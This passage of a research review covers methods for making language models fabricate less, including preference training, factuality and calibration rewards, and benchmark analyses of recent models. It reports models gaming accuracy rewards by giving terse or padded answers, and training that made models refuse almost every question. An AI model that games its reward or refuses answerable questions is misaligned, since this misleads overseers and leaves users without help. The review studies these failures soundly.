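Training on answers ranked using Wikipedia removed 61% of the errors in biographies and about half of those in medical answers, and it added correct facts in both. DPO can't have taught the model facts about people who weren't in the DPO training data, so it must have led the model to use more of what it had already stored. Ranking answers by confidence instead removed nearly as many errors from biographies but lost a few correct facts.

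Human checkers also found a gain, judging 58% of biographical facts correct after SFT and 85% after DPO in a test with the older Llama 1. Their check matters because the same automated fact-checker chose the training pairs and scored the results, so the model might have learned to exploit its mistakes. The gains were smaller when training started from Meta's chat model, where average errors fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography and only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer. All the test subjects were common medical conditions or people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so the results are little evidence of what would happen with lesser-known people.

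### Why better examples can make a model worse

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested where the preferred responses should come from. They gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate, and then trained the same model on those biographies without the documents.

| Llama 2 7B, facts per biography | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 |
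| Base model with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by accuracy | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to own | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In the last row, the winning biographies were generally more accurate than the losing ones, yet training on them raised the number of errors from 22.0 to 34.9. They were full of details the model didn't know, which suggests the imitation problem seen in SFT, and it appears to be worse in DPO. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by generating both responses in each pair with a model that had no documents.

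The full FLAME method applies this lesson to Llama 2 70B and to all kinds of instructions. A model sorts the instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't. For factual instructions, SFT uses the base model's own responses instead of human ones, an approach related to the knowledge-aligned SFT of Becker and colleagues. DPO then uses ordinary preference pairs, which reward following instructions, and pairs that favour the model's most accurate response over its least accurate one.

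| Llama 2 70B | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Factual instructions, correct | Factual instructions, incorrect | Preferred to standard SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 29.0 | 27% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 22.9 | 34.6 | – |
| Standard SFT, DPO on factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 41% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 | 51% |

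FLAME made 19% fewer errors in biographies and 26% fewer on factual instructions than the standard pipeline, with slightly more correct facts and no loss of helpfulness. But its biographies still contained more errors than those written after standard SFT alone. They contained about twice as many errors as the base model's biographies (28.5 against 13.5), along with many more correct facts. FLAME thus reduces the errors added by training for helpfulness but does not eliminate them. Training on factual pairs alone led to fewer errors, but the responses were shorter and less popular.

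### How models exploit a reward for accuracy

DPO uses a fixed set of responses, while in online reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new ones, which gives it many more chances to find a weakness in the reward. For example, if the reward is the share of claims that are true, a response with one true claim and no false ones scores as well as a response with 50. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that models trained this way learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers.

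Rewarding the number of true claims as well creates a different loophole. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one of their early models called him an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the response}]$$

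$T$ is the number of claims in the response, and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. The last term adds $\mu$ if another language model prefers the response to one from the starting model, which should discourage irrelevant answers. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. Even the first term slightly favours detail, because when every claim is supported, a response with one claim scores 0.5 and a response with nine scores 0.9.

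Checking every response during training is slow, but checking claims in parallel cut the time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds. After training, the share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower on average across six benchmarks, and responses contained 23% more supported claims. The judge preferred the new responses to the starting model's slightly more than half the time. On these figures, the method adds correct information as well as removing errors.

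### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models using five published methods, including FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. FLAME again improved accuracy in biographies, but judges preferred its responses to the standard model's 38% of the time, compared with 51% in the original study. The researchers had to replace the original judge and reward models, which may explain some of the difference. With Chen and colleagues' reward, the share of supported claims rose by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the number of supported claims fell by about 10%. That run used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence against the full method.

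Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. FactAlign, one of the other three, labels individual sentences as well as whole responses. KnowRL and FAITH, both from 2026, train on short questions and give credit for some refusals. The table shows claims per biography and results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with the numbers of unsupported claims and wrong answers worked out from the paper's figures:

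| Method | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 15.6 | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 15.4 | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.1 | 15.3 | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 18.5 | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% |

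None of the methods produced more supported claims than the starting model. FLAME's biographies contained fewer supported claims as well as fewer unsupported ones, and its wrong answers on SimpleQA mostly became refusals. FAITH reduced biographies to a few words because it was trained on short answers and its reward accepted them.

The starting model declined most SimpleQA questions, and training with Chen and colleagues' reward halved the share it declined. Wrong answers more than tripled, while right answers rose by less than two percentage points. The reward scores only long responses and has no term for declining, so a model can decline fewer short questions while its biographies stay much the same. A change in answer format may also have contributed.

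Amatya and colleagues also criticise this reward for giving credit to true but irrelevant claims. They found such claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies. But the other methods that produced long biographies had similar or higher rates, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited the loophole much in this run.

The fact-checker's errors are a more basic limit. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, the fact-checker was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It rejects a true claim if the search finds no page to support it. Solheim's real birthday could therefore earn no more reward than an invented one, and such a reward could teach a model to leave out obscure facts.

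These experiments used small LoRA adapters, one run per method, and less training than the originals. They don't rule out larger gains at full scale, but they show that the published gains are not easy to obtain.

### A penalty for wrong answers

For short questions with known answers, a simpler remedy is to score a refusal above a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing has a higher expected score than refusing only when the probability of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. The same threshold applied to labelling training questions "I don't know". It is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

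Giving credit for refusals has the same effect. If we add $L$ to each score and divide by $1+L$, a right answer still earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a refusal earns $L/(1+L)$. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because the threshold is easy to read. If a refusal earns 0.75, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

The change reverses the pressure in the earlier GRPO example, in which a model gave two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the usual reward, the refusal got a normalised score of −0.58. If right answers score +1, wrong ones −1 and refusals 0, the average reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.857, so the refusal now gets

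$$A=\frac{0-(-0.375)}{0.857}\approx+0.44$$

Each right answer scores +1.60 and each wrong one scores −0.73. The seven attempts average −0.06, so training now favours declining to answer over attempting. With this reward, a refusal gets a positive score whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

The difference is greatest on questions the model can't answer correctly. Under the usual reward, a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal teaches the model nothing, but with the penalty for wrong answers, the refusal gets a normalised score of +2.65. However, if none of the eight answers is a refusal, normalisation turns rewards of +1 and −1 into the same scores as rewards of 1 and 0. The penalty then has no effect, so this method can't teach a model to decline unless it already does so occasionally.

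### What the penalty achieves in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this reward on two instruct models. They trained the models on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward that treated refusals as wrong. The table gives averages over the four sets:

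| Model | Before training, right / wrong | Refusals scored as wrong, right / wrong | Refusals scored 0, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

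The trained models gave wrong answers 32 to 49 percentage points less often than the starting models. Right answers rose by 7 points for Llama with documents and fell by 1 to 4 points in the other three cases. The reward therefore mostly replaces wrong answers with refusals. This is still a good trade, because compared with training that scored refusals as wrong, it avoided three to eight wrong answers for each right answer lost.

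Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which gives a direct test of the threshold rule. With right and wrong answers at +1 and −1, a guess earns $2p-1$ on average, so a reward of $a$ for declining puts the threshold at $(1+a)/2$. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
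| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Refusals rise with the confidence threshold, as they should. When the threshold rose from 50% to 75%, the model declined another 9.7% of questions. Right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the extra refusals replaced right answers. That is within the 50% to 75% range expected if the extra refusals were exactly the questions on which the model was between 50% and 75% sure.

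The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for refusals works best, but they rank the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scoring that the 0 reward trains for. If the ranking gave half a point for each refusal, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would come first, at 51.6 against 49.2.

The learned caution also seems more selective than the caution from supervised refusal training. On school mathematics problems, which are very unlike the training questions, the model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training. A model trained on CRAG with fixed "I don't know" labels declined 91% of the same problems. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of scoring the model's current answers. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels, based on 256 attempts at each question before training, the results got slightly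 worse. They attribute this to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

Generous credit for refusals can instead teach a model to refuse too often. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, the model ended up refusing almost everything in every run that used the published code's learning rate and in every run that skipped a preliminary round of SFT. The released KnowRL model's SimpleQA score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but the model declined most questions, and the score leaves refusals out of the denominator.

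### Stating the penalty in the question

A single penalty for wrong answers can't suit every use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift could be dangerous while a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes its scoring rules. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer more often when errors are heavily penalised.

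They tested this on four commercial models with SimpleQA, both with and without the check that compares two answers and declines if they disagree. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
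| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's score, and the check raised it further. But the models adjusted too little. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues emphasise that the check improved scores at every stated penalty, including zero, whereas it had lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring. A developer who used open rubrics would therefore have no reason to reject it. But the comparison at zero is not like for like, because the researchers changed the check there to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining, which raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

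In this experiment, the researchers evaluated models but didn't train any on questions with stated penalties. They acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model still needs a sensible default.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best guess along with an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Bounded DPO only restrains the growth of overconfidence, whereas Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward accurate confidence directly. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer and scores it as

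$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If it gives one date for Solheim's birth a 60% chance and another 40%, the first date earns 0.36 on average when stated with 60% confidence, but only 0.20 when stated with 100% confidence. The second date earns at most 0.16 on average.

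Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, would still reward this strategy even with the first term included. An answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows to be wrong would score 0 if given with 0% confidence.

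Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs of text, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
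| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's calibration error equals its error rate, which suggests that its stated confidence was near 100% on every answer. It had not been trained to state its confidence, so it is a weak baseline. The separate confidence model is a fairer comparison, and RLCR did slightly better than it without needing a second network.

RLCR did not reduce the number of wrong answers on HotpotQA. Its reward also does not encourage the model to decline, because even a one-in-365 guess at Solheim's birthday, given with 0.3% confidence, earns slightly more than zero. The benefit depends on a user or program acting on the stated confidence. That confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so a strict cut-off would also discard many right answers. On unfamiliar question sets, the model sometimes gave high confidence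 to several contradictory answers.

### Teaching wrong answers to disagree

Stated confidence can also vary when a model gives the same answer in different words. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, therefore train a model so that repeated sampling becomes a better guide. Their method, CSR (Calibration with Semantic Reward), scores answer $j$ as

$$r_j=Q_j+\lambda\big[Q_ja_j+(1-Q_j)(1-a_j)\big]$$

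$Q_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $a_j$ is the share of the other sampled answers that agree with it. The reward rises with agreement for right answers and falls with it for wrong ones. For example, three of eight answers might give Solheim's true birthday, four the same wrong date and one a different wrong date. With $\lambda$ at 1, each right answer scores 1.29, each of the repeated wrong answers 0.57 and the lone wrong answer 1. Training should therefore make wrong answers more varied, and a later user who sees the samples disagree will know not to trust them.

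This reward can favour a wrong answer over a right one. Yu and colleagues raise $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. When $\lambda$ is 1.2, if two of eight answers are right and the other six all differ, each right answer scores 1.17 and each wrong one 1.20. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27% accuracy on HotpotQA with CSR, compared with 31% with RLVR and 19% before training. With the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3%. Averaged over four question sets, though, CSR's accuracy was within 2 points of RLVR's for all three models tested.

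The table gives four-set averages. The ranking score measures how well confidence separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The last two columns show the share of all questions that a model both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off:

| Model | ECE, RLVR | ECE, CSR | Ranking score, RLVR | Ranking score, CSR | Answered wrongly, RLVR | Answered wrongly, CSR |
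|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 22.1% | 20.9% |

Calibration error fell by 37% to 57%, but wrong answers fell by only about 1 point or less on average across confidence cut-offs. That average includes lenient cut-offs, where the model answers nearly everything and better confidence estimates can't help. The benefit is larger at strict cut-offs. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a cut-off that let through 10% of the questions the model got wrong kept about 70% of those it got right, compared with less than 40% for any other method tested. To estimate confidence, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and compared every pair, making 120 comparisons per question. Replacing the language model that made these comparisons with a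 simple word-overlap test hardly changed the calibration error, but it made confidence less useful for ranking, especially for answers written as full sentences.

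## Do current models fabricate less because they know more or because they decline more?

Recent models from the leading labs give fewer wrong answers to short factual questions than their predecessors, mainly because they decline more of the questions they can't answer. The best models also answer more questions correctly than the best models did a year ago, but where the two effects can be separated, the extra correct answers account for much less of the improvement. Long answers with citations still contain many errors.

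### Two small models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of the research by Kalai and colleagues compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below come from the GPT-5 system card and differ slightly from the results of the researchers' later test. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
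|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong-when-not-right rate | 99% | 33% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, so better knowledge can't explain why its error rate fell by 49 points. It was also selective about what it declined. If o4-mini had declined half of the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%.

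When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that declining would earn no credit, its error rate rose to match o4-mini's, so the two models differed mostly in how readily they guessed.

### Splitting an improvement in two

The error rate $e$ depends on accuracy $a$ and the wrong-when-not-right rate $h$, because $e=(1-a)h$. One can therefore split any change in the error rate into two parts:

$$\Delta e=-\bar h\,\Delta a+(1-\bar a)\,\Delta h$$

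$\Delta$ means the new model's figure minus the old one's, and a bar means the average of the two. The first term is the effect of getting more questions right, and the second is the effect of guessing less on the rest. For the two models above, the first term is +1 point and the second is −50 points.

For newer models, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the needed figures in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version, now called v1, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm reports accuracy, a hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one) and a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

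In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 4 points, to the 63% given in Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis lists accuracies of 56% and 55%, while The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point fall in the hallucination rate. In percentage points of all questions, the changes work out roughly as follows:

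| Old and new model | Change in wrong answers | Part from more or fewer right answers | Part from guessing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | −49 | +1 | −50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra (AA-Omniscience v1) | −19 | −3 | −16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro (AA-Omniscience v1) | −16 | +1 | −17 |

Guessing less accounted for about 85% of Astra's improvement and all of the improvement in the other two cases. Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, continued the pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that its accuracy was 51%, lower than that of both older Gemini models, and its hallucination rate was only 15%.

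This split somewhat understates gains in knowledge, because a model that declines a question it could have answered correctly loses accuracy even though its knowledge hasn't changed. The best models do seem to have gained knowledge. The highest accuracy on v1 was 56% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was new, and it had reached 67% by autumn 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best net score rose much more. It was 4.8 when the benchmark launched in November 2025, with only three models above zero, and it has since reached 44.

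### The position in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced v1 with a version of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Models answer without tools such as web search.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives enough figures to estimate how several leading models responded across all the questions. The Opus row also uses a 50% hallucination rate that the firm published in October. "Neither" includes partial answers as well as refusals.

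| Model and effort setting (v1.1) | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | under 50% | about 2% | about half or more | 4% | 46 or less |

The Argon row is an estimate based on its hallucination rate and its absence from the top three net scores.

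Fable gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Carbon per 100 questions. It is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. These figures also don't prove that Fable knows more, because Carbon would match Fable's accuracy if it had to answer the questions in its "neither" column and got a quarter of them right.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. That would mean 18 wrong answers per 100 questions if its accuracy were 70%, and 24 if it were 60%. GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of 51% comes from v1 of the benchmark, so the rise isn't evidence that OpenAI's models got worse.

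The model with the lowest hallucination rate isn't necessarily the most useful. Per 100 questions, Carbon gets at least 9 more right than Argon and only two or three more wrong. The lowest rate on v1 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably didn't know most of the answers and declined nearly all of those questions.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis weights accuracy at 10% of its Intelligence Index and the absence of hallucination at 5%. Suppose Fable answered one more question in 100 correctly instead of declining it. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would be out of 31 questions it didn't answer correctly, rather than 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. That would subtract about 0.11 points, cancelling the gain. Still,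 the index does penalise wrong guesses, unlike nine of the ten benchmarks in the survey by Kalai and colleagues.

### Why published figures disagree

News reports often leave out which version of the benchmark they cite. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* and Tom's Hardware both give Argon a hallucination rate of 15%, while Artificial Analysis now lists 4%. A change in the benchmark's questions probably explains most of the gap. Engadget also gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 54%, but Artificial Analysis reported 51%; 54% is the figure for another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate, and Carbon leads on net score.

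Models with similar net scores can also behave differently. Based on published rates, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 44 on v1, but Argon got 51% right and 7% wrong, while Astra got 63% right and 19% wrong.

Laboratories' own figures are harder still to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) used archived copies to track changes to the post announcing GPT-6 Astra. Early copies listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later the same day listed 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. The revision increased the apparent improvement from about a threefold reduction to nearly a fivefold one.

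OpenAI's figure for Astra is 2% and Artificial Analysis's is 51%, so the two tests must measure very different things. Even as a share of all AA-Omniscience questions, Astra's wrong answers came to about 19%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's published safety results for Argon also show fewer hallucinations. He adds that Google compares Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever makes Argon look better. A lower rate alone doesn't show whether such a model learned more or declined more.

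### Longer conversations

Short questions test one fact at a time, but people often ask for explanations with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source cited for it doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

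The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% and GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 53.8%. With search, the rates fell to about 30% and 38.2%. Claude's larger drop gave it the lower rate of the two.

These rates can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 short questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines 35. Artificial Analysis would report a hallucination rate of 12.5%, because it divides the 5 wrong answers by the 40 questions not answered correctly. *HalluHard* divides by all the claims a model makes, including the correct ones, so the same model would score 5 out of 65, or 7.7%. *HalluHard* also counts a true statement as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it, and its questions are deliberately difficult.

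Search is a third way to reduce fabrication, since a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to know it or decline to answer. It works very well on simple questions. GPT-5 Thinking with search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, close to the limit set by errors in the benchmark. Search works less well when a model has to report what a source contains. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of its claims that failed the content check from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. With search, the models had mostly stopped inventing papers but still cited real papers for claims those papers don't contain.

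Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, and hallucination rates generally rose as conversations went on. Programming was the exception, possibly because later requests were narrower, such as a fix to a single function.

Reasoning generally lowered the rates, but more reasoning effort didn't always help, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart. Fan and colleagues point out that models wrote longer answers with more claims when they reasoned more. Longer answers raise the number of false claims, but they raise the share of claims that are false only if the added details are less reliable than the rest.

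In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined questions about things that Fan and colleagues had made up, but fabricated much more about real but obscure subjects, such as rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. The researchers suggest that the training data contains enough fragments about such subjects to prompt an answer, but too little for the answer to be correct. This fits Anthropic's account, in which a half-familiar name can switch off a refusal even when the model lacks the fact. Ingrid Solheim, with her single obituary, would belong to the obscure group. A benchmark that used only invented names would therefore overestimate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

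### Why a new product is not a training stage

None of these comparisons shows which stage of training made a model decline more. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may differ in pretraining data, size and reasoning methods as well as post-training. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, which could reflect a larger network, and larger models generally know more. In *HalluHard*, the hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60% for Claude Opus.

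Testers are also measuring a product, which can include more than one model. Artificial Analysis labels its Claude results "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model may answer some of the questions. A hidden system prompt can also affect refusals, as the experiment with GPT-5-mini shows, and a developer can change that prompt without retraining the model.

To isolate the effect of a training stage, researchers need to test copies of one model from before and after it with the same prompt. OpenAI published such comparisons for InstructGPT in 2022 and for GPT-4's calibration in 2023. The Allen Institute for AI has released the checkpoints of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, so others can run their own tests. In the biography test on Olmo 3 7B, unsupported claims more than halved between SFT and RLVR while refusals rose sharply. Declining more therefore seems to explain much of the drop there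 too, but the model has only 7 billion parameters, and its developers used a different recipe from those used for Astra, Claude or Gemini.
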